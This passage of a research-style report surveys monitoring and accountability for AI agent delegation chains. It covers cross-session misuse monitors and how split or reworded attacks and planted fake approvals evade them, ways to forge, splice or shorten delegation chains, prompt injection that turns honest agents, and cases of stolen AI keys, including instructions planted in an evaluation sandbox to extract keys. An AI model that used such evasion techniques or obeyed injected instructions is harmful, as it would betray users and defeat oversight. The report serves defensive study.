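*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines the easier case, in which the provider can trace every request to one user. The researchers split biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse into harmless-looking parts. They then tested whether detectors could distinguish these parts from similar fragments of questions that models answer freely.

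Llama Guard 3, a standard safety filter, scored an AUC of 0.60 when classifying one prompt at a time. The AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Training the filter on examples of the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

The researchers then showed the detector each user's most recent requests. This worked when about half of them were harmful, but failed when many harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the recent set. An improved version selected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from histories of 10 to 400, and passed them to a model. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained filter. Collecting the requests helped much more when the model reading them could recognise a pattern.

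Harmless requests mixed in with the rest still raised the false-alarm rate considerably. In the calculation above, a request equally likely under both explanations has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the result. Real monitors don't multiply known ratios, so irrelevant requests can make their judgments less accurate.

A capable model that reads every message in one combined log can still miss many attacks. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares this approach with two others on two sets of 54 scenarios, which mix attacks with harmless traffic. In the second set, a program had softened the wording of the attacks, and 12 of them were undetectable from any single session. Recall, the share of attacks caught, fell by about half from the first set to the second, both for a judge that saw one session at a time and for the model that read the whole log. The logs fitted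 easily into the model's context window, so missing text did not cause its drop in recall.

The third system kept a running memory of the 50 most telling fragments and passed only those to the same model. Only its recall held up on both sets. Azarafrooz also warns that messages in the full log that are harmless in separate sessions can form an instruction that hijacks the monitor when they are joined. The benchmark is small, uses only Anthropic's models and relies on first-draft prompts, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for any exact ranking.

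Neither experiment shows what to do when nobody knows which accounts belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, a study with the same lead author as the 2025 one, built a monitor that links requests by content:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. Software converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
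3. The system adds the request to the nearest cluster of similar requests, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from different sessions, a second model reads the most suspicious items together and decides whether to refuse.

Only a small share of requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay. The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations from coding and web tasks, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it:

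| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. These gains are useful but modest, and the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. One of the study's examples has 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means turning away about 400. A real provider's traffic probably contains a much smaller proportion of attacks.

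Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, using 1,159 user names. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed detection, so the developers changed the monitor to consult several clusters at once. Ambiguous examples also stayed in the clusters' memory too long and caused false alarms. Switching user names hid the testers less well than one might expect, because they reused variants of their own attacks. The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers planted fake approvals and similar text to mislead the second model.

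The harmful tasks in this study were hacking exercises, and the harmless traffic was mainly other kinds of work. The results therefore show that a monitor can separate hacking from ordinary programming when someone scatters the hacking across requests. They are much weaker evidence that it could separate Ana's test from an intruder's. None of the three studies tested identifiers that agents pass along a delegation chain. Such identifiers could connect a flaw lookup to a port scan even if the two requests shared no wording.

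### Recording the link

The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would record such connections so that nobody has to infer them. Each party keeps records of its own part in a task:

| Record | Who makes it | Example from Ana's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The user's side | Ana asks for a test of the web server |
| Delegation | The agent that hands over work | The planner lets the scanning agent list ports until 11:00 |
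| Action | The agent that acts | The scanning agent calls the scanner service at 10:30 |
| Service | The outside service or tool | The scanner receives a request to list the web server's ports |

There is also an authorization transition record for changes in permission, such as an approval, a narrower scope or a revocation. By reading these records in sequence, an auditor can work out what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

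A small block of data called the audit context travels with each request and connects the records. In the scanning agent's token, it might look like this:

```
"audit": {
  "trace_id": "web-test-0112",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "planner", "scanning-agent"]
}
```

The `trace_id` is the same throughout Ana's test. The `parent_id` points to the event that led to this one, here the record of Ana's request, so an auditor can reconstruct a branching task. But the examples in the draft allow only one parent per event, so they would not fully describe an agent that combines the work of two others. Despite its name, the `delegation_chain` field is a plain list for tracing, not the set of signed records that Liu and colleagues propose. The signed evidence of delegation stays in the token's `act` claim.

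The context could also travel in a web request header. A header is easier to add to existing software, but any program along the way could change an unsigned one. Some services don't use OAuth tokens. Replying to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one or more steps rely on cookies or API keys. The trace ends at such a step unless the caller passes the context on separately.

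Suppose the web server crashes at 10:40. The auditor searches for the `trace_id` and finds Ana's request, a delegation that allows only port listing, and the scanner's record of a test that exploits a flaw. The scanning agent's own record describes a port listing. This mismatch points to the scanning agent, and the auditor can see the mismatch only because the scanner kept a separate record.

Kühlewind and Birkholz argue against relying on an agent's own log because the agent may omit an action, and whoever controls the agent can alter the log afterwards. A language model may also describe its actions wrongly even if no one has tampered with it. Under their design, the service records the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it, and the auditing service is independent of the agent. They also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies of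 its records to the agents it deals with, but this requires more trust in the agents' operators.

Two optional mechanisms make the records harder to dispute. The first, attestation, ties a record to the environment that produced it. In its weakest form, attestation is a statement the agent signs about itself. In a stronger form, a separate verifier checks evidence of which software was running and how it was configured. This could show that the scanning agent was running the approved version at 10:30, but not that that version behaved sensibly.

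The second is a transparency log, a list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. Whoever makes a record signs it and submits either the record or a hash of it. The operator adds the entry and returns a receipt that fixes its position in the list. Public logs of website certificates use a similar method. Once the scanner firm has a receipt for its 10:30 record, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed when the log accepted it, or show two auditors different versions of it. However, the log can contain false records, and it has no trace of records that nobody submitted. An auditor can detect some omissions by comparing the parties' records, as in the crash case.

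All of this works after the fact. Azarafrooz criticises the equivalent practice in ordinary security monitoring, searching logs of past events, because an attack may have succeeded by the time analysts find it. The criticism is fair if the aim is prevention, but the records could still help a victim learn which systems an intruder reached, and help Ana's company establish which agent broke its server.

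The records are also less complete when an intruder runs the planner, because the intruder controls the interaction and delegation records and can invent them, leave them out or start a new `trace_id` for every request. The provider and the scanner firm still have their own records, but no shared identifier to join them. Investigators can sometimes use other traces to link accounts without the operator's cooperation. The draft does not claim to handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among everyone involved.

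### The proposal at the IETF

The architecture is still an individual draft. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request for an IETF session intended to form a working group. It lists six existing groups whose technology overlaps with the proposal, including OAuth and WIMSE. According to the request, the proposal would reuse existing protocols, with some extensions, and its only entirely new component would be a data model for audit records.

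Kühlewind filed the request on 22 May and revised it twice by 28 May. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the public history of the request contains no reason. The proposal still got its session in San Francisco in November. The agenda included a discussion of scope and charter, an overview of the architecture with time for the difference between logging and auditing, and use cases from consumers and from companies that rent cloud computers. No decision on a charter had become public by early December.

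### What the records reveal about lawful users

Linked records reveal as much about lawful users as about intruders. Besides the traveller with a medical condition, Flanagan mentions people who might want an agent's help because a disability makes websites hard to use or because they are working out whether they can afford to retire. Advertisers and data brokers already infer such things from web browsing, and reliable links between a person's agents would give them more data. Flanagan is particularly concerned that information meant to establish trust in an agent could let different services match its user's activities, even if none of them set out to identify that user.

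Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge the problem. An outside firm could estimate the size of a task from the `trace_id`, identify the participants from the chain, and infer how the work was organised from the `parent_id` fields. Companies that trace requests through their own systems already use this kind of data to profile accounts, and attackers use it for reconnaissance. Someone who stole the audit records of Ana's company could learn which servers it had tested and perhaps what was wrong with them. Even a transparency log that contains only hashes reveals when an interaction took place.

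The first four measures below come from their draft. The last two are more general techniques for limiting what a credential reveals:

| Measure | What it protects | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| A different identifier for each service | Services cannot easily match their records of one user | Each service can judge only the requests it received |
| An identifier encrypted to a chosen auditor | The service cannot use it to link requests | Nobody links them until the auditor looks |
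| Only hashes in the transparency log | The text of prompts and results | An auditor must get the text from whoever kept it |
| An opaque code at the company's boundary | The people and agents inside the company | The receiver depends on the company to explain the code |
| Selective disclosure | Facts the service doesn't need, such as a name | Small if a stable identifier remains visible, large if not |
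| Identity revealed only under legal process | The user's name, unless a court orders its release | Small for detection, but identifying the user takes longer |

How much per-service identifiers weaken the evidence depends on where the requests go. If all 30 requests in the earlier calculation reach one AI provider, they share an identifier and the evidence is still 2,600 to 1. If they go to ten services, the evidence at each service falls back to 2.2 to 1 unless another party can link the records. An auditor with the key to an encrypted identifier could link them, but would need a reason to look, and none of the ten services has seen much to report.

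Selective disclosure can make it harder to link requests that belong to one task. In a common version, the issuer signs a separate fingerprint of each claim, and the holder reveals only the claims that a service needs. Ana's agent could show that it acts for an employee with permission to test this server, without revealing which employee. But the signature is the same each time she uses the credential, so services that compared their records could recognise it. An issuer can prevent this by giving her a batch of single-use credentials. Thirty requests might then appear to come from 30 different people, and the evidence from each would be only 1.3 to 1.

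For the calculation, an observer needs to know only that the same person or organisation sent the requests, so a stable pseudonym is enough. The issuer of the pseudonyms could keep the matching names and release one if a court orders it based on the linked requests. This preserves most of the ability to detect an attack but slows the investigation.

Flanagan's objection still partly applies to a stable pseudonym. A record of someone's medical needs, housing search and job interviews may identify them without a name, and it reveals their habits either way. A new pseudonym for every task would protect those habits better, but an intruder could then split an attack into many tasks, each under a different pseudonym. As a compromise, a provider could keep stable pseudonyms only for higher-risk work such as security testing. Ana would lose some privacy at work, but someone who asked an agent to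 find a flat would not. The provider would first have to recognise the risky work, which is difficult when the individual requests look harmless.

Monitoring without identifiers also reduces privacy. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues needs no names or shared identifiers, but it compares each user's conversations with those of other users. In either case, someone holds sensitive records that an intruder would like to steal, and a list matching pseudonyms to names would be especially valuable.

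## How can a delegation chain be forged, stolen or misused?

Besides stealing stored records, an intruder can interfere with the delegation chain while Ana's task is running, or start a false one. How much the scanner service can detect depends on where the dishonesty lies:

| What goes wrong | What the scanner service sees |
|---|---|
| An agent in the middle alters or drops part of the chain | A failed signature, or a plausible but false history if the agent only left something out or had the right key |
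| The root lies about its identity or purpose | A chain that passes every check |
| An outsider presents a stolen token | A valid token, perhaps without proof that the presenter holds the matching key |
| Someone starts a new chain partway through | A valid chain that is too short |
| An honest agent follows hostile text | A genuine request for something Ana never wanted |
| An intruder takes over an agent that has already delegated work | Valid tokens, exactly as before |

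### An agent that rewrites the history

Signatures stop simple tampering. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the delegator signs each step, and the signature covers the receiver's identity, permissions and time limit. To add hosts to its own permissions, a scanning agent would have to forge the signature of the planner that delegated to it.

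*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) examines four ways to edit a chain: inserting a record with no real parent, removing a record from the middle and rejoining the ends, moving a record to a different chain, and changing an early record after later ones depend on it. If each record contains a signed hash of the record before it, a verifier can detect all four, provided every key is still secret. If each record's depth is also signed, the verifier can detect a chain that someone has cut short.

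In two of the three designs that Liu and Yu compare, only the receiving side signs the link to the sender, so an attacker who steals the scanning agent's key could claim that any planner whose records are visible had delegated the work. The third design needs signatures from both sides, so the false claim fails. In a live test, it verified all 30 genuine tasks and rejected a forged claim, and the average task took 813 milliseconds instead of 771. The planner's signature in the `delegation_chain` proposal serves the same purpose, which is a good reason to make it mandatory. No design prevents this forgery if both operators collude or the attacker has both keys.

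A compromised agent can also take the subject token from one task and the actor token from another and submit them in a single exchange. A February 2026 post to the OAuth working group's mailing list described this attack as "delegation chain splicing". Both tokens are valid, so the login server signs a new token for a delegation that never happened. A `may_act` claim limits who may act for the user but doesn't show that both tokens came from the same task. In a reply, Ayesha asked whether the server should check `may_act` and the audience together or whether one would be enough. Prasad and colleagues require the server to confirm that the agent presenting a token was its intended recipient. They expect this to reduce such attacks but not to eliminate confused deputies.

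A restriction can also disappear without any forgery. *NostrAgent* (2026) lets a delegation leave resources or actions unrestricted, and its verifier compares each delegation only with the one before. If a planner limited to two hosts passes on a permission with no list of hosts, the next agent could name fifty. Asor's rule avoids this by treating a missing limit as unlimited and having the service refuse the token.

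### An experiment with four agents

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) tested how well an agent at the end of a chain can detect such changes, using a health-insurance workflow they built on A2A with invented data. A Reimbursement Client starts a claim, a Patient Agent writes the authorization, a Hospital Agent validates the claim, and an Insurance Agent makes the final decision. The authorization covers the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action.

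The Insurance Agent has two things to verify: that the Hospital Agent really sent the request, and that the request stays within the original authorization. Donno and colleagues ran four configurations, each of which added a layer of protection to the one before:

| Configuration | Added protection | Median local processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | None beyond the ordinary workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
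| C1 | Signed information about the current caller, using Secure Passport | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the authorization and the path it took | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | The sender's signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

The evidence in C2 includes a hash of the authorization, the list of handovers, an expiry time and a single-use number. The Insurance Agent can recompute the hash to detect changes, such as a different amount.

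The researchers then tried 15 attack conditions, and the prototype rejected 14 of them:

- impersonating the sender
- altering the request text, the caller information or the evidence
- changing any of the five authorization fields
- adding an unauthorized agent to the path, or substituting a different destination
- replaying an old request or old evidence
- using expired evidence

Five of these attacks, repeated 100 times each, failed in all 500 attempts, and all 400 honest runs succeeded. The checks are deterministic, so the repetitions show that the prototype behaves consistently but don't measure how likely it is to catch other attacks.

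In the fifteenth condition, the researchers added permission to approve reimbursements to the scope that the Patient Agent had passed to the Hospital Agent. The verifier accepted the expanded scope because it checked the order of the participants and the final destination but didn't compare each scope with the next. This condition tested only the verifier, and an outside attacker would still have needed the key that protects the evidence.

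C2 protects its evidence with a MAC, and every component that creates or verifies evidence shares the same secret key. In a separate test, the Hospital Agent was given this key. It raised the limit from EUR 120 to EUR 9,000, recomputed the hash, added its own legitimate entry to the path and computed a new MAC. It then signed the request with its own genuine key, and the request passed all of the Insurance Agent's checks. The MAC worked correctly, but it could prove only that the evidence came from one of the parties with the shared key, which included the Hospital Agent.

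Public-key signing would have prevented this. If the Patient Agent had signed the authorization with a private key that only it held, the Hospital Agent could have read it and passed it on, but changing the limit would have invalidated the signature. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature throughout the chain, having each agent sign its own handover, or using tokens such as macaroons, whose permissions an intermediary can only narrow. In the fifteenth case, a signature would stop others from adding a permission to the Patient Agent's handover, but the Insurance Agent would still have to compare the scopes in case the Patient Agent itself passed on more permissions than it had.

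The 5.11 milliseconds is a short time compared with the seconds a model may take to respond, though 5% of runs took more than 13 milliseconds. The figures exclude network traffic, encrypted connections and storage. All four agents also had the path in advance, whereas Ana's planner might choose its subagents during the task. The prototype loses its record of past requests when it restarts, and the researchers did not test simultaneous duplicate requests or several copies of the verifier. They also did not cover how keys are distributed, replaced or revoked.

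### A dishonest root

Suppose the Patient Agent had written EUR 9,000 into the authorization from the start, for a treatment that cost EUR 120. Its signature would be valid, and every later agent could pass the amount on unchanged. The signature shows only that the amount has not changed since the Patient Agent signed it, not that it was correct. To find the error, the insurer needs information from another source, such as a bill signed by the hospital, and even that does not help if the hospital is part of the fraud.

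The same applies to Ana's scan. An intruder could register a company, run its login server and issue a token for an invented employee with the purpose "security test". The scope could be narrow, every agent could hold its own key, and each handover could obey the subset rule. All the checks would pass because they compare later statements with the first one. The scanner firm can detect the lie only by comparing that first statement with something the intruder doesn't control, such as the signature of the server's owner.

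*PCM* (2026), a protocol for verifiable messages between agents, adds a partial check at the root. Before the system issues the first permission in a chain, a designated person other than the recipient must approve its exact terms. The verifier separately confirms that the issuer is a named person and not the recipient. In a benchmark, the verifier rejected all 11 permissions that the researchers had re-signed with the system's own key to imitate a faulty signer. Requiring approval would make it harder for a single dishonest employee to order a scan of the payroll server, because a colleague would have to agree, but it would not help against the intruder's company, which could invent the colleague too.

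*HDP* (2026) records the human decision itself, tying a person's signed authorization to the delegation chain in a token that services can verify offline. The token could give an investigator good evidence of which key approved a task, but the service must already know whose key it is. Liu and Yu's design has the same dependency because it assumes a registry that admits only authorized operators. If anyone could enrol, false operators would look the same as real ones.

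The scanner firm can pay another company to verify signatures, but according to *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026), choosing which root to trust is the only task it cannot outsource. If it accepts any login server with a valid web certificate, it will also accept the intruder's server.

Many agents do not yet have a root signature to verify. *HDP* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

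### A stolen token

Intruders have already stolen credentials for AI services. A copied token looks genuine to the scanner service unless the service requires proof of possession.

An agent in the chain may also steal a credential. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, points out that A2A has no built-in protection against an agent that keeps a credential it was supposed to pass on. An attacker who controls that agent could use the credential later and collect another with each new task. The paper recommends tokens that work at only one service and only with the sender's key. It also recommends identifying the originator and the delegation chain in a signed token, carried in a core A2A field or a standard extension, because the party issuing credentials currently can't see who started the task.

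Proof of possession fails if the thief also has the key. McGuinness (2026) discusses this problem in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, which proposes that each agent sign a statement that it took part in a handover and agreed to a particular destination. Someone with a stolen key can produce statements that look exactly like genuine ones. The recipient can't revoke these individually, so it has to stop trusting the key, which also invalidates the agent's genuine statements. Short expiry times limit the damage.

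An agent's signed statement can also be reused in a new token. The agent signs it before the token exists, so anyone who has received it, including the login server, can attach it to another token for the same user, agent and destination until it expires. McGuinness therefore forbids services from accepting the statement in place of proof of possession for the current request.

*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) limits what a thief can do with a stolen token by issuing single-use tokens that each permit one action on one resource. If the thief uses the token before the scanning agent does, the agent's request fails, which at least gives Ana's company a sign that something is wrong.

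### A chain that starts halfway

An agent may be able to hide the earlier part of a delegation chain by submitting a different type of token, without forging or stealing anything. *OAuth Actor Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) distinguishes access tokens, which can bring a delegation chain into an exchange, from ID tokens and refresh tokens, which establish only the user. If the scanning agent has obtained Ana's ID token, it can submit that instead of the planner's access token. The company's server may then issue a token that names Ana as the user and the scanning agent as the actor but omits the planner.

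The planner's limits may disappear too. An ID token has no scope, so the server could not learn from it that the planner had restricted the agent to listing ports until 11:00. With a refresh token, the server must stay within the permissions Ana originally approved, but these may be much wider than the planner's instructions.

To the scanner service, this looks like a short chain in which Ana delegated directly to the scanning agent. Signed depth counts don't help, because the new chain has its own correct count. McGuinness's proposal for signed handovers lets a service require a statement from every agent that appears in the token, so a new chain with one agent and one signature is complete. A stable task identifier doesn't help either if the new chain gets a new one.

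A company can't ban such exchanges outright, because an ID token is the normal way to bring a user into a chain. It could let the planner, but not the scanning agent, start chains, and have the login server enforce that rule at each exchange. The scanner firm could also refuse any scan that lacks the planner's own signature, but it would have to do so every time. McGuinness warns that a dishonest issuer would leave the signatures out rather than forge them, so a service that also accepts tokens without them gains no protection.

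### An honest agent that follows hostile text

An attacker can use prompt injection to misuse a delegation chain in which every token and key is genuine. Suppose the attacker plants an instruction to scan the payroll server in a message that the web server returns. If the scanning agent obeys, it presents its real token and proves possession of its real key. A token that covers only the web server would block the scan, but the standing credential from the confused deputy example would allow it. If the planted instruction is instead to leave an open port out of the report, no authorization check will help, since the agent needs no permission to omit it.

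Muruaga argues that prompt injection is therefore an authorization problem as well as a model problem. An agent that can't send messages outside the company can't leak documents that way, whatever it reads. Making models more resistant helps, but has not been enough. Muruaga cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, in which between 0.5% and 8.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. A second benchmark found success rates of 13% to 43% across six frontier models.

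To measure what outside controls can do when a model has already given in, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The test covered 609 combinations of tasks and attacks:

| Attacker's aim | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Send data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroy data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
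| Change records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, so the gateway could not tell the two apart. The other four exploited a gap in the list of forbidden combinations. These results suggest that outside controls are worth having even with a strong model, but that they work best when the attacker wants something very different from what the user asked for.

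Zhou and Zhang propose a rule that information an agent reads may influence a decision but cannot grant authority. A document can supply facts for a report, and a trusted company directory can supply the recipient's address, but neither can approve sending the report to anyone else. To apply the rule, the system must track where each piece of information came from and what that source may decide.

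Signatures on an agent's output don't prevent the attack either. In Liu and Yu's design, the operator's software signs a hash of everything the agent releases, so it would also sign a report that an attacker had dictated. An investigator could still use the signature to prove which operator released the report.

### An agent compromised after it has delegated

Suppose a monitor finds at 10:20 that an intruder has taken over Ana's planner. The scanning agent's token is valid until 11:00, and the agent may be working normally. The company could revoke the tokens. Under *Agent Control Protocol*, revoking one agent's token automatically invalidates every token that descends from it. This is safe but also stops harmless work.

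Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a more selective response. They separate the authority that an agent received, D, from the authority it may use at time t, E(t), and require that

E(t) ⊆ D

The token fixes D. A policy outside the language model determines E(t) from the reported condition of the agents in the chain: normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. When an agent tries to use a protected tool, a gateway stops the request and a decision program takes these steps:

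1. Verify the agent's identity and its delegation path.
2. Confirm that the requested action is within D.
3. Look up which upstream agents matter for this action.
4. Read their latest accepted status, and that of the branch of the task.
5. Allow the action only if the policy permits it under all of those conditions.

The decision applies to one request, so the next request needs a new one. If a required status report is missing or too old, the program refuses the action. Khan and Syed illustrate this with a user who delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. C may read and write a resource, and the policy treats A's condition as relevant to writing but not to reading:

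| Situation | Decision for C |
|---|---|
| A is normal | Reading and writing allowed |
| A is degraded | Reading allowed, writing refused |
| A's status is missing or out of date | Writing refused |
| C has read untrusted material | Writing refused on this branch, other branches unaffected |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | No change |
| The user never delegated writing | Writing refused whatever the agents' condition |

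In the fourth case, the effect also travels up the chain to Agent B. B's work on that branch must be reassessed because it may rely on what C returns, but B can continue with unrelated tasks. The policy can also put the branch into a "jail" mode with very few permissions. Jail mode only refuses requests at the gateway, unless a separate sandbox isolates the program.

Khan and Syed specify their model and give worked examples, but report no measurements. They acknowledge that a flexible conventional policy engine could make the same decisions if someone supplied it with the condition of upstream agents. Supplying that information is the hard part in Ana's case, because the gateway would be at the scanner firm and would need current reports about a planner inside another company. If those reports stopped arriving, the firm would refuse legitimate scans.

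The model also relies on separate monitoring to detect a compromised agent, and it can't undo a scan that finished before the report arrived. An intruder who has controlled the planner from the start also controls the status reports and can keep listing the planner as normal.

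## Whose AI accounts have intruders used?

An intruder's agents need an AI model to run on. If the model belongs to a commercial provider, every request arrives under some customer's account, and that account is the obvious identity to put at the root of a delegation chain. An intruder can get access in four ways, each of which would put a different identity there:

| Source of access | Identity at the root of the chain |
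|---|---|
| An account the intruder opened | The name, email address and payment card the intruder supplied, any of which may be false |
| A key or account stolen from a customer | The customer |
| Access bought from an unauthorised reseller | The reseller, or a customer whose credentials the reseller uses |
| A model the intruder runs alone | Whatever the intruder chooses to write |

Most of the recent cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic gives each group it has observed misusing AI a label that starts with GTG. Anthropic picked notable cases rather than typical ones, so the cases don't show which kind of access is most common.

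### Accounts that intruders open

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an earlier case, GTG-2002. In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and write ransom notes. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. In a file of standing instructions for Claude, the criminal claimed that the work was security testing under official support contracts.

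Anthropic banned the accounts involved. It did not mention stolen keys in its report, so the criminal had probably opened the accounts. A delegation chain would then have started with the details given at registration and a false claim that the purpose was authorised testing.

An intruder can also use a new identity for each piece of work. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that a Russian-speaking malware developer appeared to run. The developer registered each account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Each conversation would have started a new delegation chain whose root was an email address no longer in use.

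Software can automate much of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that UNC6201, a group linked to China, tried to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. The script is meant to get past the usual checks for automated sign-ups, including codes sent by text message. UNC5673, also linked to China, used a tool that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. An orchestrator could use such a pool to send out parts of one task under different roots.

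Opening an account can still leave evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with known hacking groups. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

### Keys stolen from customers

Programs usually call a commercial model with an API key, and developers sometimes publish a program with the key still inside. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 built a scanner to find such keys in public containers, which are ready-to-run software packages. The scanner also tested whether the keys worked.

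The hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist's program switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The campaign broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that the hacktivist tracked as targets. The agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform alone.

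GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. The affiliates also stole their targets' AI keys during several break-ins. They used one victim's key for about three weeks while they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued their attacks on a nonprofit and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. The provider's records would have attributed all of this activity to the customer whose key they had stolen.

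GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, took production keys for several AI providers from a sandbox, an isolated environment where an AI vendor ran automated evaluations. The attacker planted malicious instructions in the sandbox, which caused it to output the keys. From then on, the attacker's system used the vendor's keys instead of its own, against both the vendor and unrelated targets.

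The same attacker then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but the attacker tried more than a dozen routes without success. Anthropic says that neither this attacker nor the ShinyHunters affiliates breached its own systems, and that the thefts took place in customers' environments.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how the theft of one of its own keys in March 2026 went unnoticed. One of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app turned the login off without warning. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

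METR's evaluations normally use large amounts of AI and produce many odd errors, so a surge in usage did not look unusual. The key had no spending limit, and METR received no bill. METR eventually realised that the extra usage did not come from any of its evaluations and traced it to the researcher's server.

### Resale value, computing power and cover

Anthropic says a stolen AI credential gives an intruder something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity is attributed to the owner.

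The first two are worth a lot of money. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such thefts have cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) describes half a million requests in eight hours, "unlimited" AI access on sale for $60, and a bill of almost $1 million for the victim. Some of the stolen computing power goes into further attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums.

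The cover an intruder gets from using someone else's account matters most for accountability. Suppose an intruder finds an API key that Ana's company left in a public container. The provider checks the key and issues a signed token that identifies the company as the principal. Every later check could succeed, as with a dishonest root, but here the company at the root is real and knows nothing about the task. If the company had registered the key to Ana personally, the chain would identify her instead.

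The signatures could make matters worse for Ana. An investigator might dismiss a bare API key in a log, since anyone could have copied it, but find a complete signed chain much more convincing. Her company would have to show that the task did not come from its systems. The interaction records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose could help, because the company would have no record of Ana making the request. However, an investigator would have to trust that the company had not deleted one.

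Stolen keys also make it harder to link suspicious requests. An intruder who switches among ten customers' keys can use ten accounts without opening any, and the owners' legitimate requests help hide the attack. If the provider bans an account, it cuts off the victim while the intruder moves to the next key.

A scanner service that required signed consent from the target's owner could still refuse the scan, because an intruder with a key from Ana's company cannot produce another firm's signature.

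### Access bought from resellers

An unauthorised reseller sits between the provider and the person using the model. Anthropic found one account, registered with a randomly generated email address, that relayed requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One was drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A delegation chain that started with this account would have had the same root for every customer, and a monitor that grouped requests by account would have mixed their work together.

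Other resellers use stolen credentials. In early 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* described Storm-2139, a network whose members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, altered the AI services those credentials opened and resold the access. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and the end users generated illicit images, including sexual images of celebrities. The harm was different from a break-in, but the attribution problem was the same because the users acted through the account of a legitimate customer who had never met them. In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that two defendants had access to reverse proxies (programs that pass on other people's requests) that used apparently stolen credentials.

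GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, stole from the buyers as well. It advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent their requests to a different model. Its software also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Someone who bought access from those resellers could then use Claude under the original customer's name.

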